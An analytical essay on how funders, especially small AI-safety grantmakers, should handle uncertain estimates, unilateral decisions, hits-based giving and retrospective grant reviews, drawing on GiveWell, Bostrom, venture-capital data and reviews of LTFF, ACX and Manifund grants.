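In GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), co-founder Holden Karnofsky made a broader case against explicit calculations. He criticised donors who multiplied rough guesses together and treated the result as a charity's expected value because they assumed the errors were as likely to go one way as the other. This method gives a wild guess as much weight as a careful measurement. It also gives charities little reason to disclose anything that might lower a high theoretical estimate.

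Karnofsky compared the problem to choosing between a restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars and one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would sensibly trust the second rating more. The beer-rating site BeerAdvocate adjusted for small numbers of reviews by adding ten imaginary reviews to each beer's rating, all at the site's average of 3.66. A beer with three real five-star reviews then scored about 3.97, and one with a hundred scored 4.88. But nobody could say why ten was the right number, and it is even less clear which average a charity's estimate should move towards.

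Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, worked out the mathematics for the post. Suppose the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and an estimate of X has an error with a standard deviation of X. The corrected value is then X/(X² + 1), which is about 0.1 for a claim of 10 and 0.01 for a claim of 100. Larger claims therefore deserve less weight if their uncertainty grows in proportion. A donor who cautiously cuts the claim of 100 by 90% would still value it at 10, which is a thousand times too high by this formula.

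Karnofsky did not want funders to apply the formula, because he thought they could rarely quantify a prior well. He preferred openly stated intuition, supported by several unrelated lines of evidence. He admitted that people could use intuition as an excuse to believe what they wanted. In a later post, GiveWell suggested requiring a minimum estimated value and then giving more weight to the strength of the evidence than to the size of the estimate.

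Toby Ord, a philosopher who helped to found Giving What We Can, agreed that donors should adjust rough estimates. But he saw this as an objection to calculating expected value badly, and said donors should still choose the option with the highest expected value when it is calculated properly. He also rejected the bell-shaped prior for extreme cases. Karnofsky's prior makes a true value of 10 practically impossible before anyone looks at the evidence, so a rough estimate would not change the conclusion. Karnofsky answered that most of his argument did not depend on the shape of the distribution.

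Amodei defended the practical point, arguing that maximising expected value might be the right goal but that writing down probabilities and multiplying them was often a poor way to pursue it. Another commenter objected that intuition often fails to notice when one project is worth ten or a hundred times as much as another, and that most of the value lies in such differences. A third cited research in which simple formulas predicted better than experts, because experts weigh the same facts inconsistently. Karnofsky accepted this for some decisions but said expected-value calculations were different because many of their inputs were guesses.

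For a small grant, the objection is strongest when a funder lets a calculation overrule everything else it knows, and much weaker when the funder uses the calculation to find out which guess matters most, such as the engineer's chance of a research career. Intuition may need correcting too. Coefficient Giving now suspects that its "models and intuitions are more often optimistic than pessimistic". This optimism is separate from the optimizer's curse, which would arise even without it.

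### Several funders, one harmful project

The optimizer's curse concerns one funder choosing among many proposals. A related problem arises when many funders consider the same proposal and any of them can fund it alone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers people who all want to do good and independently judge whether to take an action. If the action is harmful, the person who most overestimates its value decides whether it happens.

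Suppose a project would do harm, and each of five funders has a 20% chance of misjudging it as good. The chance that at least one funds it is

1 − (1 − 0.20)⁵ = 67%.

With ten funders, the chance rises to 89%. If three of the five had to agree, it would fall to 6%. These figures assume that the funders' mistakes are independent. Funders who read the same assessments and talk to the same people will often be wrong together, and if they always agreed, the chance would be 20% however many there were.

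Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies, including sharing information, holding a vote, or imagining how the others would vote. People who can't communicate can instead require a higher estimate before acting. If true values average zero and vary as much as the errors do, two people do best by acting only on estimates above 0.54, and four people on estimates above 1. The opposite problem occurs when anyone can block a good project. If a good grant needs approval from two people who each have an independent 20% chance of wrongly rejecting it, it is rejected 36% of the time.

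Manifund gives its regrantors the power to act alone that worries Bostrom and colleagues. Manifund argues that people with specialised knowledge or personal contacts notice a few opportunities that others miss, so many people's first $100,000 of grants will be better than a professional's last $100,000. In October 2023 the regrantor Joel Becker learned that Rob Long, an expert on AI consciousness, was unsure whether to ask AI companies for a desk and access to their models. Becker paid $7,200 for five weeks of Long's time so that Long could do research instead of applying for jobs. A committee that had never met Long might have seen little in writing to justify the grant.

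The arithmetic behind the warning supports this argument equally well. If a project is good but so unusual that each of five funders has a 20% chance of recognizing that, its chance of being funded is 67% if any one of them can approve it alone and 6% if three must agree. Coefficient Giving does not require consensus because it thinks consensus filters out unusual ideas.

Bostrom and colleagues concede that conformity may not have served people well in the past. Daniel Ellsberg probably would not have leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, if he had deferred to others with access to them. But they reply that people may remember mavericks' successes better than their failures, and that earlier societies may have been too deferential and so needed more independence.

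Whether a funder should decide alone or seek agreement from others should depend mainly on how much harm a mistaken grant could do. If Becker had misjudged Long, Manifund's donors would have lost $7,200. A grant for research that might speed up AI progress could harm everyone, so a regrantor considering one should ask whether other funders have already turned the project down and why. If four informed funders declined it because of the danger, that should count for far more than if they were too busy to look at it.

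### How much disappointment should a funder expect?

Suppose again that true returns average 1, and that true returns and errors each have a standard deviation of 1. A fund that accepts the top 37% of proposals, roughly the Long-Term Future Fund's share, would estimate its chosen grants at 2.4 on average and get 1.7. A fund that accepts only the one proposal in every twenty with the highest estimate would estimate 3.6 and get 2.3. The second fund has better grants but falls further short of its estimates, so judging the funds only by that shortfall would wrongly favor the first.

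Someone reviewing the first fund years later should therefore expect an average shortfall of about 0.7. Nobody would be at fault for it, except perhaps for leaving the estimates uncorrected. If the grants had returned only 1.0, selection would explain half of the 1.4 shortfall. For the other half, the fund's errors may have been larger than it thought, or general enthusiasm for the field may have raised all its estimates together. Such enthusiasm would not change the ranking, but it would put too many grants above the bar.

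The reviewer also needs to know whether the recorded estimates were raw or corrected. In titotal's simulations, corrected estimates for the top project were too high about as often as they were too low. If a funder has made the right correction, its grants' results should not fall short of the corrected estimates on average. If they do fall short across many grants, the funder's prior was too generous or it trusted its raw estimates too much.

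## Why fund projects that will probably fail?

In 2016, Holden Karnofsky set out the case for hits-based giving. He suspected that much of the best philanthropy was likely to fail, and argued that Open Philanthropy should be willing to fund work with a more than 90% chance of failure. Five years earlier, he had warned donors not to take rough estimates literally. The two positions are compatible, because a funder can distrust any calculation that promises an enormous return and still expect a few of its grants to achieve far more than the rest.

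He thought grantmakers shouldn't insist on strong evidence, a high chance of success or the agreement of experts, because these requirements would exclude the kind of project that becomes a hit. He also argued against giving extremely high weight to avoiding conflicts of interest, since the people who best understand an unusual idea are often the grantmaker's friends.

Coefficient Giving has since rewritten the piece more cautiously and removed the passage about conflicts of interest. It still has no preference in principle between its two $1 million example grants. But it now cites the real costs of failed bets, as well as doubt about its estimates, as a reason to choose the safer one. It expects many grants to perform about as well as predicted, and it asks investigators to forecast each grant's chance of success. If staff aren't sure what success would look like, they don't fund the project.

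### What past successes can show

Coefficient Giving points to a few major philanthropic successes. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for crop research that led to the Green Revolution, which many people credit with saving about a billion lives. Katharine McCormick funded the research behind the contraceptive pill, and the March of Dimes charity funded Jonas Salk's polio vaccine. A funder with one such success and many failures would probably still have done a lot of good per dollar.

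One large success can outweigh many failed grants. In Coefficient Giving's example, $1 million prevents 500 deaths. If the Rockefeller Foundation deserves only 1% of the credit for the Green Revolution, it saved 10 million people, which would cost $20 billion at that rate. The foundation could have wasted a great deal of money on other projects and still saved more lives per dollar. But the example doesn't show how often such successes happen. Many other funders may have taken equally bold risks and achieved nothing, and historians have little reason to write about them.

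In *How many hits does hits-based giving get*, Peter Hurford proposed counting the failures too. One version of the plan was to take the ten largest foundations from 1975 to 2000, add up the good done by their biggest hits, and divide that by the foundations' total spending. Hurford offered $1,500 for the research, later raised the offer to $2,000, and found a volunteer. In August 2017 he reported that the project wasn't feasible in that form. Most foundations had no public digital records of their grants, and the rest usually had none from before 2000.

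Some famous successes may not have been long shots. *High-risk high-reward philanthropy*, an essay in favour of the approach, reports finding no record that McCormick thought the research was unlikely to work. It also describes a 2018 study in which Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, assessed seven vaccine programmes. Three looked better than donating to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes mosquito nets, but only about twice as good if 60% of people were vaccinated. The other four looked considerably worse, so a donor who bought nets instead of backing long shots might have done about as well.

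Coefficient Giving also lists its own hits and misses. It began funding David Baker's protein design laboratory in 2017, when Baker was struggling to attract steady funding for his plans to use machine learning, and he won a Nobel Prize in 2024. But its grants for genetically modifying mosquitoes to fight malaria have advanced the science without yet saving lives, and governments never authorised most of the pandemic funding its grantees campaigned for. Naming the failures is useful, but nobody can calculate a hit rate from these examples without a count of all the grants.

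Another argument for funding risky projects is that they are neglected. If an idea has strong evidence and wide appeal, someone has probably funded it already. Philanthropists can support stranger ideas because they don't answer to voters or shareholders. This is plausible, but *High-risk high-reward philanthropy* acknowledges that it has no concrete evidence that other donors avoid risk, and notes that the advantage would disappear if they all stopped avoiding it. In AI safety the advantage may already have shrunk, since several of the main funders accept a high chance of failure. Karnofsky himself warned that a funder with only a superficial understanding of a field would tend to pick projects that others had rejected for good reasons.

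### The comparison with venture capital

Karnofsky compared hits-based giving to venture capital, in which investors buy shares in new companies and make most of their money from a few of them. Several datasets fit this description. *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation* (Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2014) examined American start-ups that first raised venture capital between 1985 and 2009. *Performance Data and the ‘Babe Ruth’ Effect in Venture Capital* (Dixon, 2015) used the records of Horsley Bridge, which invests in venture funds. *The Markets Are Great . . . but Venture Outcomes Haven’t Changed Much* (Levine, 2019) gives figures from the investor Correlation Ventures on more than 21,000 financings. *Venture capital is not even a home run business* (2016) gives further Horsley Bridge figures and describes Kleiner Perkins's first fund, which dates from 1972.

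| Investments | Lost money | Large successes | Share of returns from large successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| US start-ups, 1985–2009 | About 55% | 6% returned more than 5 times the investment | About 50% |
| Horsley Bridge, 1985–2014 | About half | 6% returned at least 10 times | About 60% |
| Correlation Ventures, 2004–2013 | Almost two thirds | About 4% returned more than 10 times | Not reported |
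| Kleiner Perkins's first fund | 6 of 17 made no profit | 2 of 17 returned more than 100 times | 90% |

None of these investors failed 90% of the time, so a funder that accepts such a rate is taking more risk than a typical venture capitalist. Dixon, a venture investor, found that the best funds stood out mainly for the returns on their most successful investments, which averaged almost 70 times the money invested, compared with about 20 times at good funds. The best funds also lost money on a larger share of their investments than the good ones.

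However, a few huge successes don't guarantee a good average. *Has persistence persisted in private equity* (Harris, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2023) compared 1,408 American venture funds with the S&P 500, an index of large companies' shares. On average, investors ended up with 1.29 times what the index would have given them. But most groups of funds that started between 1999 and 2006 did worse than the index, while later ones did much better. The Kauffman Foundation reviewed its own investments in about 100 venture funds and found that only twenty had beaten the stock market by more than 3% a year.

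Venture funds look even less favourable after an adjustment for risk. *Risk-Adjusted Performance of Private Funds* (Brown, Lundblad and Volckmann, 2025) found that American buyout funds, which buy established companies, had done better than American venture funds on this basis. *What Do We Actually Know About Private Fund Performance* (Swedroe, 2026) explains that venture funds are much more exposed than buyout funds to swings in the stock market, and that their extra returns largely vanish once this is taken into account. A grantmaker has less reason to make this adjustment, because a research project's success has little to do with share prices. But the result is a reason not to assume that investors get a good return simply because they accept many failures.

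Choosing well seems to matter more. Harris and colleagues found that when a manager's previous fund was in the top quarter, the next one returned 2.22 times as much as the index on average, compared with 0.75 times when the previous fund was in the bottom quarter. Investors could not have captured all of this difference, because they had to commit their money before the earlier fund's final results were in. When funds were ranked using the information available at the time, the averages were 1.81 and 1.01. Successful managers may be better judges, or the best founders may approach them first. A grantmaker whom researchers respect could also hear from the best applicants first.

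Even skilled investors struggle to tell which of their chosen companies will do best. Kerr and colleagues obtained the scores that partners at one successful venture firm gave each company when they first invested. The correlation between these scores and eventual returns was only 0.1, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The firm had already turned down the companies it liked least, so its partners may have been better at avoiding hopeless ones than this figure suggests.

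### Grants without prices or profits

Venture investors can negotiate the price of their shares, and a lower price gets them more of the company for the same money. In a model published by the CFA Institute (2026), a 10% better price raised after-tax returns by 10–12%, while making very large successes 10% more frequent added only a fraction of that. A grantmaker gets no share of a project's success, whatever it pays.

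Grants have no market price, which can work in the funder's favour. The founder of a promising company can charge investors more, but a researcher usually asks for living costs. A project that might produce $10 million of value can therefore cost the same $40,000 as one that might produce $100,000. But without a market price, the funder also can't check its own estimate of a project's value against one.

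Venture investors eventually learn how much money they made, and managers with poor results find it harder to raise another fund. A grantmaker without hits can continue as long as donors believe one is coming. The risk of harm also lowers a grant's expected value. If the $40,000 stipend has a 10% chance of doing $1 million of good and a 5% chance of doing $1 million of harm, the possible harm reduces its expected value from $100,000 to $50,000. That is 1.25 times its cost, so the grant no longer passes a bar of twice its cost.

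### How many grants does it take to get a hit?

Suppose each grant has an independent 10% chance of being a hit. The chance that ten grants produce no hits is

0.9¹⁰ = 35%,

and for thirty grants it is 4%. If the hit rate is 2%, thirty grants produce no hits 55% of the time.

A low hit rate can be better than a high one if the hits are large enough. The table shows three imaginary funds that make only $40,000 grants, and assumes that any grant that isn't a hit is worth nothing.

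| Hit rate | Value of a hit | Average return per dollar | Chance of no hits in 10 grants | Chance of no hits in 30 grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $100,000 | 0.75 | 3% | Less than 0.01% |
| 10% | $1 million | 2.5 | 35% | 4% |
| 2% | $10 million | 5 | 82% | 55% |

The fund with the 30% hit rate nearly always has successes to show its donors, but it produces less value than it spends. The fund with the 2% hit rate is the best of the three, even though its first thirty grants will more likely than not all fail.

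That fund depends on hits worth 250 times their cost, which may be unrealistic. *High-risk high-reward philanthropy* cites the writer Brian Tomasik's argument that most charities probably don't differ in cost-effectiveness by more than 10 to 100 times. One of his reasons is that someone else would probably have funded an exceptional opportunity anyway. If a hit were worth at most 100 times its cost, a 2% hit rate would return at most twice the money spent.

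The fund's results would also be a poor guide to its true average return. Thirty grants cost $1.2 million, so the fund returns nothing if it has no hits, 8.3 times its spending if it has one, and 16.7 times if it has two. After thirty grants, an evaluator would see either a complete failure or a fund that looked much better than it was. Kleiner Perkins's first fund also depended on a few hits, and would have returned a tenth as much without its two best investments.

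The average is even less stable when some hits are far larger than others. Othman (2020), in *What AngelList Data Says About Power-Law Returns In Venture Capital*, studied 1,808 early investments made through AngelList. The profitable ones roughly followed a power law, meaning that each tenfold increase in return is rarer by the same factor. Othman's best estimate of that factor was about 20. If it were 10 or less, there would be no long-run average, because new record successes would keep pushing the average up no matter how many investments someone had already made. At 20 an average exists, but estimating it well takes a very large number of investments.

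Othman then simulated managers who each picked ten of the investments at random. Someone who had put the same amount into all 1,808 would have beaten about two thirds of these managers before fees, because most of them missed the few enormous winners. AngelList has an interest in this conclusion because its platform lets people spread their money over many start-ups. But the result also matters for comparing grantmakers, because if hits are this unequal, most people who make ten equally promising grants each will get below-average results.

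The earlier probabilities hold only if each grant succeeds or fails independently. Suppose instead that thirty grants all support one approach to AI safety, which has an even chance of being sound. If it is sound, each grant has a 20% chance of being a hit, and otherwise they all fail. Each grant still has a 10% chance of being a hit overall, but the chance of having no hits rises from 4% to 50%. Funding other approaches would reduce that chance, but more grants for the same approach would barely change it.

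### Can "most grants fail" excuse any record?

If a funder expects most grants to fail, it can describe almost any record as bad luck. This worry came up over a $500,000 grant from Open Philanthropy to Helena, an organisation working on health policy. *Questions about OP grant to Helena* argued that the funder should have published more information about the grant. The grant's investigator replied that, after reference calls and considering similar concerns, they had seen enough of a case for a hits-based bet, especially since the funding bar was lower at the time. An outsider can't assess that answer without knowing what success would have looked like and how likely it seemed.

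A funder can make its claims testable by writing down what would count as a hit, how likely that is and how much it would be worth. For a research stipend, a hit might mean that at least two other teams use the recipient's method within three years. Defining a hit in advance prevents the funder from later applying the label to whichever grant did best.

The funder can then decide how many grants in a row without a hit would count against its claimed hit rate. If it requires a run that would happen less than 5% of the time if the claim were true, it needs 29 grants for a claimed rate of 10% and 149 for a claimed rate of 2%. At $40,000 each, those grants would cost about $1.2 million and $6 million respectively.

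Many individual grantmakers will never make enough grants for this test. Manifund's 22 regrantors have made an average of about 15 grants each. A regrantor with a true hit rate of 10% would have no hits in 15 grants about one time in five, and one with a true hit rate of 2% would have none about three times in four. Testing the platform's 331 grants together would be more informative.

A fund that fails the test might still be worth supporting. Thirty grants without a hit would be surprising if the true hit rate were 10%, but would happen 21% of the time if it were 5%. At 5%, the $40,000 stipends return 1.25 times their cost if a hit is worth $1 million, and 2.5 times if it is worth $2 million. A funder with a bar of 2 should stop in the first case and continue in the second, so it needs to state the value of a hit as well as its probability.

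Early signs can give a faster answer. Suppose almost every hit begins with outside researchers building on the work, and the funder expects this to happen with one grant in five. If that expectation is right, there is only a 4% chance that it happens with none of fourteen grants. The funder has to choose the sign carefully, though, because some hits look unimpressive at first. A rule that required early growth in student numbers might have led a funder to give up on MATS after its first cohort of five.

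### Paying to find out

Some grants, like the first one to Robert Miles, are worth making partly for what the funder will learn.

Kerr and colleagues give a simple example of why such tests can be valuable. A project costs $110 and has a 1% chance of being worth $10,000, so on average it loses $10. Suppose a test has a 10% chance of a good result, and a good result raises the project's chance of success to 10%. A project that passes the test then has an expected profit of $890. Since one in ten passes, an investor should be willing to pay up to $89 for the test, even though the project will usually fail it.

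A funder can use a small grant in the same way. Suppose a research project would cost $200,000 and has a 10% chance of producing a result worth $3 million. Its expected value is $300,000, or 1.5 times its cost, so a funder that requires at least 2 times the cost would turn it down. But the researcher could first spend two months on a $20,000 pilot.

| Result of the pilot | Chance | Chance that the full project then succeeds | Expected value of the full project | Decision |
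|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 20% | 40% | $1.2 million | Fund it |
| Poor | 80% | 2.5% | $75,000 | Stop |

The funder always spends $20,000 and has a 20% chance of spending another $200,000, so it spends $60,000 on average. The average value is 20% of $1.2 million, or $240,000, which is 4 times the cost. The plan has an 8% chance of producing the $3 million result, slightly less than if the funder paid for everything at the start, but it is a much better use of money because the funder avoids paying for most of the failures.

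Like the calls to a researcher's former colleagues, a pilot is worth nothing if it can't change the decision. If a good result raised the chance of success to just 12%, the full project would be worth $360,000, less than the $400,000 needed to pass the bar, so the funder would refuse whatever the pilot showed. The benefit also disappears if the funder continues after a poor result because it likes the researcher or has already spent money. Other funders can learn from a failed pilot only if someone publishes what went wrong.

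Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2016), in *Financing Entrepreneurial Experimentation*, argue that it is virtually impossible to know a new venture's potential without making a series of investments. But relying on cheap early tests affects which ideas get money. Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2018), in *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital*, found that investors had begun to give small amounts to more start-ups and abandon them more readily. This favoured innovations whose prospects became clear quickly and cheaply over complex technologies, for which early tests cost more and reveal less. An AI safety funder that insisted on two-month pilots might likewise favour experiments on existing models over theoretical work that takes years to show promise.

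## What became of past small grants?

The examples of hits-based giving use invented hit rates of 2%, 5% and 10% because no AI safety funder appears to have published a real one. Few people have tried to find out how often small grants succeed, which requires reviewing old grants, including the failures.

### The Long-Term Future Fund's grants from 2018 and 2019

In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021), Sempere reviewed grants from the fund's November 2018 and April 2019 rounds. The grantees had about two years to produce something before his review. For each grant, he briefly searched Google and two online forums popular with AI safety researchers, then judged how it had gone. He contacted few people, to keep the cost down, and left out five grants, worth $195,000, because of perceived conflicts of interest.

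| How the grant turned out | Grants | Money | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better than expected | 6 | $178,500 | 22% |
| About as expected | 5 | $147,250 | 18% |
| Somewhat disappointing | 3 | $80,000 | 10% |
| Failed | 3 | $110,000 | 14% |
| Too little information to judge | 6 | $287,900 | 36% |
| All grants reviewed | 23 | $803,650 | 100% |

Sempere described this as a 30 to 40% success rate, which part of him found disappointing. In his table, 11 of the 23 grants (48%) did at least as well as expected, which is slightly more favourable. The true figure could be from 48% to 74%, depending on the six grants he could find little about. At first he was inclined to count those six as failures, but he followed up on some and learned that the grantees had produced work and either not published it or put it somewhere hard to find.

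Sempere said he judged each grant by whether it achieved the fund's stated purpose or something similarly valuable, so none of these percentages is a hit rate. A workshop that took place as planned could count as a success even if it changed nobody's work. An enormous success would also fall in the same category as a mildly pleasant surprise, and one reader pointed out that a single grant might have produced 99% of the value.

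Another reader's first reaction was that the results looked too good and that the fund should have been taking more risk. Long shots usually produce less than their expected value, as nine in ten of the $40,000 stipends in the earlier example would. Yet 11 of the 17 grants that Sempere could assess met or beat expectations. Some of them may have been fairly safe, but he was probably also comparing each grant with a typical good result, which is easier to reach than an average that includes rare hits.

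Sempere published only two of his assessments in full. One covered the $39,000 grant to Robert Miles, which he rated more successful than expected. Miles's nine videos from the two years after the grant averaged 107,000 views, about five times his earlier audience. Sempere put the cost at 7 cents a view, assuming one grant a year. The cost is about 10 cents a view based on the $99,000 that Miles received from the fund's first two grants. Sempere added that the real test was whether the videos produced researchers, donors or wider social change, which was still uncertain.

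The other grant was $50,000 for Kocherga, a community centre in Moscow for people interested in rationality and effective altruism. Its organiser, Vyacheslav Matyuhin, told Sempere that the grant had kept the centre open until 2020, and that it had then become financially independent and moved online, with about 100 to 120 registrations a week. Sempere judged that the grant had been as successful as expected, but he relied mostly on the organiser's word. He thought the case for the centre's impact was much the same as it had been three years earlier, which left its value uncertain.

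Sempere showed the full review to some of the fund's managers, a few of whom found it somewhat useful. Outsiders can't see how he judged the grant for *Harry Potter* books for olympiad medallists, for example, or whether it was among the grants he left out. He did report that people who had already done the kind of work they proposed fared much better than others, and that individuals did better than the few organisations. People who asked for money to run conferences and workshops generally delivered them. Only one grant paid for somebody to learn new skills, so the review is almost no help in judging stipends like the software engineer's.

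### Updates from ACX Grants

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, has published a longer set of results. He announced one group of grants in late 2021 and another in early 2024, totaling about $3 million. Most had nothing to do with AI, but they averaged around $40,000 each, similar in size to the Long-Term Future Fund's grants, and were often just as speculative. His *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* has 73 numbered entries, most of which give the grantee's own account followed by any comments from Alexander.

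Seventeen entries have no reply from the grantee. Several people told Alexander that his request had gone to their spam folders, so silence didn't necessarily mean failure. He learned from public sources that one silent grantee now runs an AI safety group at the University of Buenos Aires. He could find nothing about two others. Another four entries give few or no results because the grantees wanted privacy or had not yet agreed what he could share. Two grantees had returned their money, one after discovering that the research would be harder than expected.

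Even when a grantee replied in full, the result could be hard to judge. One grantee campaigned for approval voting in Seattle, which lets people vote for as many candidates as they like. The city council put a rival reform on the same ballot, and the rival narrowly won. In his entry on the grant, Alexander asked whether this was a success and said it was unclear whether the new system was any good. In his closing summary, however, he listed the rival measure's passage among his grantees' achievements.

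One research grant led to a published survey of attitudes towards experiments that deliberately infect volunteers to test vaccines. Alexander liked the paper, but he couldn't tell whether it would change anyone's mind or make such experiments more likely. Funders of AI safety papers have the same difficulty predicting their effects.

Some grants led to something quite different from the proposal. A team funded to write software for checking drug trial designs switched to AI safety after GPT-4 came out, and two of its members later worked at Anthropic. A political candidate lost an election and joined an AI policy think tank. If these people now do valuable work, a reviewer has to decide how much of it to credit to grants that paid for something else.

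Alexander also tried a financial sanity check. He estimated that start-ups from the programme were worth about $50 million in total. If an early investor would have owned 5% of that, the stake would be worth $2.5 million, roughly four times what the start-up grants cost. About a fifth of the grants had gone to would-be start-ups, so he guessed that the charitable projects were worth four times as much, or $10 million. This assumes, without testing it, that the charities did as well as the start-ups. He acknowledged that much of the start-ups' value came from one company and that the valuations were old. He was leaning towards running another round, though he didn't find the case overwhelming.

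He was most impressed by his lobbying and advocacy grants. Good Ancestors, an Australian organisation, gave evidence on AI safety to the country's Senate and, in his view, did enough to justify a substantial part of the programme's cost. But he wondered whether lobbyists were simply better than scientists at sounding successful.

The same doubt applies to another of Alexander's conclusions, that people with strong credentials usually did better than small, improvised start-ups, which resembles Sempere's finding about grantees with experience. Both may be right, but established people are also more likely to have a website, press coverage and somebody to answer email, and both reviewers relied heavily on such evidence. Alexander overlooked one of his own successes for years, although he tried to follow the founder's work. He had funded a team to repeat psychology experiments, and by the time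 he noticed its progress, it had completed eleven attempts and *Vox* had published an article about it.

### The successes that funders choose to show

When Manifund was raising money in 2026, it published a list of its best past grants. It had asked an AI assistant to rank all its past grants with hindsight, and it used the assistant's top five choices and its eighth. Timaeus, the research group that received $143,000 in 2023, came first. The table lists the others, with Manifund's account of what happened next.

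| Recipient | Amount and date | Later history |
|---|---|---|
| Rob Long, for research on AI consciousness | $7,200, October 2023 | Founded Eleos AI, which has raised over $2 million and assessed the welfare of the AI model Claude Opus 4 |
| Neuronpedia, originally a game about the inner workings of AI models | $2,500, July 2023 | Became a set of research tools used by Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
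| Joseph Bloom, an independent researcher | $25,000, July 2023 | Released a widely used software library and now leads work on model transparency at Britain's AI Security Institute |
| WMDP, a test of AI models' knowledge of weapons and hacking | $190,000, January 2024 | Became the standard test in research on making models forget dangerous knowledge |
| ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast | $38,000, September 2023 to August 2024 | Grew from a part-time operation costing $35,000 a year to five full-time staff |
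| Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models scheme against their developers | $335,000, August to December 2023 | Grew from eight people to about forty and tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before release |

The grants on this list mattered more to some recipients than to others. Neuronpedia and ChinaTalk had received no outside funding before, but Apollo had already raised $2 million from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Manifund's regrantors provided about a seventh of Apollo's early money, and Manifund found this grant less exciting than some of the others. Bloom had already been doing independent research for six months and might have continued for a while without the $25,000, though perhaps not long enough to finish the library.

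According to Manifund's public data, the seven recipients, counting Neuronpedia and Bloom separately, received about $741,000 of the $5.1 million that regrantors have given to 201 projects. The list therefore leaves out 194 projects and about $4.4 million. Many of those projects are too recent to judge, since 146 of the 331 grants belong to the cycle that began in spring 2025. The 185 earlier grants were worth about $3.1 million, and roughly a quarter of that went to the seven successes. That is a respectable share if the successes are as good as they look, but nobody has published a similar account of the other three quarters.

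Coefficient Giving's best-known example is the first $250,000 for the project that became MATS. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, quoted by Hazell, said the idea came from students linked to a Stanford group, who wanted a summer programme to prepare software engineers for AI safety careers. He added that former participants now make up a meaningful portion of the safety staff at some of the biggest AI companies and government institutes. However, MATS admits only 4 to 7% of applicants, and many of those it admits might have entered the field anyway. The share of alumni who work in AI safety, 80%, is therefore an overestimate of the programme's effect.

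Manifund and Coefficient Giving chose these examples because they had succeeded. They are good evidence that a small, early grant can precede something large, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens. A careful funder with many moderate successes and a careless one with seven lucky grants would produce much the same list.

### Do judges agree after the event?

To calculate a hit rate, reviewers have to agree on which grants were hits. Sempere (2022), in *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants*, asked six researchers to compare the value of nine grants about four years after Open Philanthropy had made them. The researchers were his friends and colleagues, and already knew something about the grants. They estimated the value the grants had actually added, compared with what would have happened without them. Most of the grants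 were for between $100,000 and $1.1 million, so they were larger than a typical stipend and had left more public evidence.

Each judge was supposed to make two sets of estimates, but one completed only the first. For the first set, the judges compared pairs of grants in an app. For the second, they compared each grant with a leading example of its type, then compared those examples with a year's work by Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher. They gave ranges that they were 90% sure contained the true value.

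Even before speaking to anyone else, judges often gave different answers under the two methods. Sempere was surprised at how often a judge's two ranges did not overlap at all. In his published results for five of the grants, this happened in 9 of 25 cases, eight of them from two judges.

They then gave a single best guess for each grant, discussed the grants for an hour, and estimated again by dividing about 100 units of value among all nine. The new ranges mostly overlapped. For a grant to Oxford University for research on the global politics of AI, they were:

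| Judge | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 48 | 90 |
| 3 | −16 | 54 |
| 4 | 41 | 124 |
| 5 (80% range) | 23 | 233 |
| 6 | 20 | 180 |

A value between 48 and 54 would fit all six ranges, and Sempere considered the judges mostly in agreement. But the first judge's range is so wide that it would overlap almost anyone's, and the third judge thought the grant might have done harm. The judges had also just heard each other's opinions, and Sempere had given them a briefing that included some of his own. He considered their agreement weak evidence of accuracy and suggested that a separate group make independent estimates.

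Many of the judges attributed most of the value to one grant, and most judges thought several grants were nearly worthless. Before the discussion, one judge gave the Oxford grant 71% of the total value, more than three times as much as the next best grant. This suggests that experts can often tell the best grants from the worst after a few years. They are much less reliable at estimating how much more valuable the best ones are, which matters most if a few successes have to make up for all the other grants.

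Sempere also tried to value the Oxford group directly, by multiplying the chances of several steps towards a safer outcome. His quick guesses were a 12% chance of human-level AI before 2030, a 30% chance that it would be built in Britain, a 90% chance that DeepMind would build it, and a 5-percentage-point improvement in the chance of its going well. He reported the result as a 0.081% reduction in the risk of an existential catastrophe, but those guesses multiply to about 0.16%. When he replaced them with ranges and changed his mind about the last step, he got 0.52%. Because he wrote out the steps, a reader can find the error and dispute each guess.

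### Why there are so few reviews

Sempere was surprised that neither the Long-Term Future Fund nor one of its large donors had already done a review like his. Cost is part of the reason. His 2022 experiment took 2.6 to 4.9 hours per grant, including his own time. If an hour of skilled work costs $100, that is $260 to $490, less than 2% of a $30,000 grant. But his judges already knew the grants and didn't interview anyone. A ten-day review, the length of Giving What We Can's evaluations of funds, would cost $8,000, more than a quarter of the grant.

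A review can't change the grant it examines, so it is worth paying for only if it improves later ones. A sizeable fund could meet this standard fairly easily. Fifty reviews of five hours each would cost $25,000, and a fund that gives away $5 million a year would recover this if the lessons made its grants just 0.5% more valuable. Sempere estimated that reviewing every grant in effective altruism, which he put at 300 to 1,000 a year, would take the equivalent of half to two full-time staff. But small funds are short of experienced grantmakers, who could instead use the time to answer applicants who have been waiting for two months.

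Reviewers also worry about hurting grantees. Sempere kept most of his assessments private because people who had taken a reasonable risk and failed might feel worse, or be treated worse, after a bad public review. His judgements were also speculative, and a mistake could do one person a lot of damage. He declined to assess grants if people had told him things about them before he planned a review. One grantee from 2019 offered to have his assessment published. But if reviewers publish only with permission, the people whose projects went well are the most likely to agree.

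Policy work sometimes has to stay private to succeed. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund said he regretted that the fund's most notable advocacy grants were private, although they made up very little of its spending. Grantees' own reports have also become harder to find. EA Funds made public reports optional for grantees in November 2021, according to a notice listed in *Effective altruism funds*, an index of forum posts. Anyone who repeated Sempere's search on later grants might therefore find less, and would be more likely to miss policy successes than published papers.

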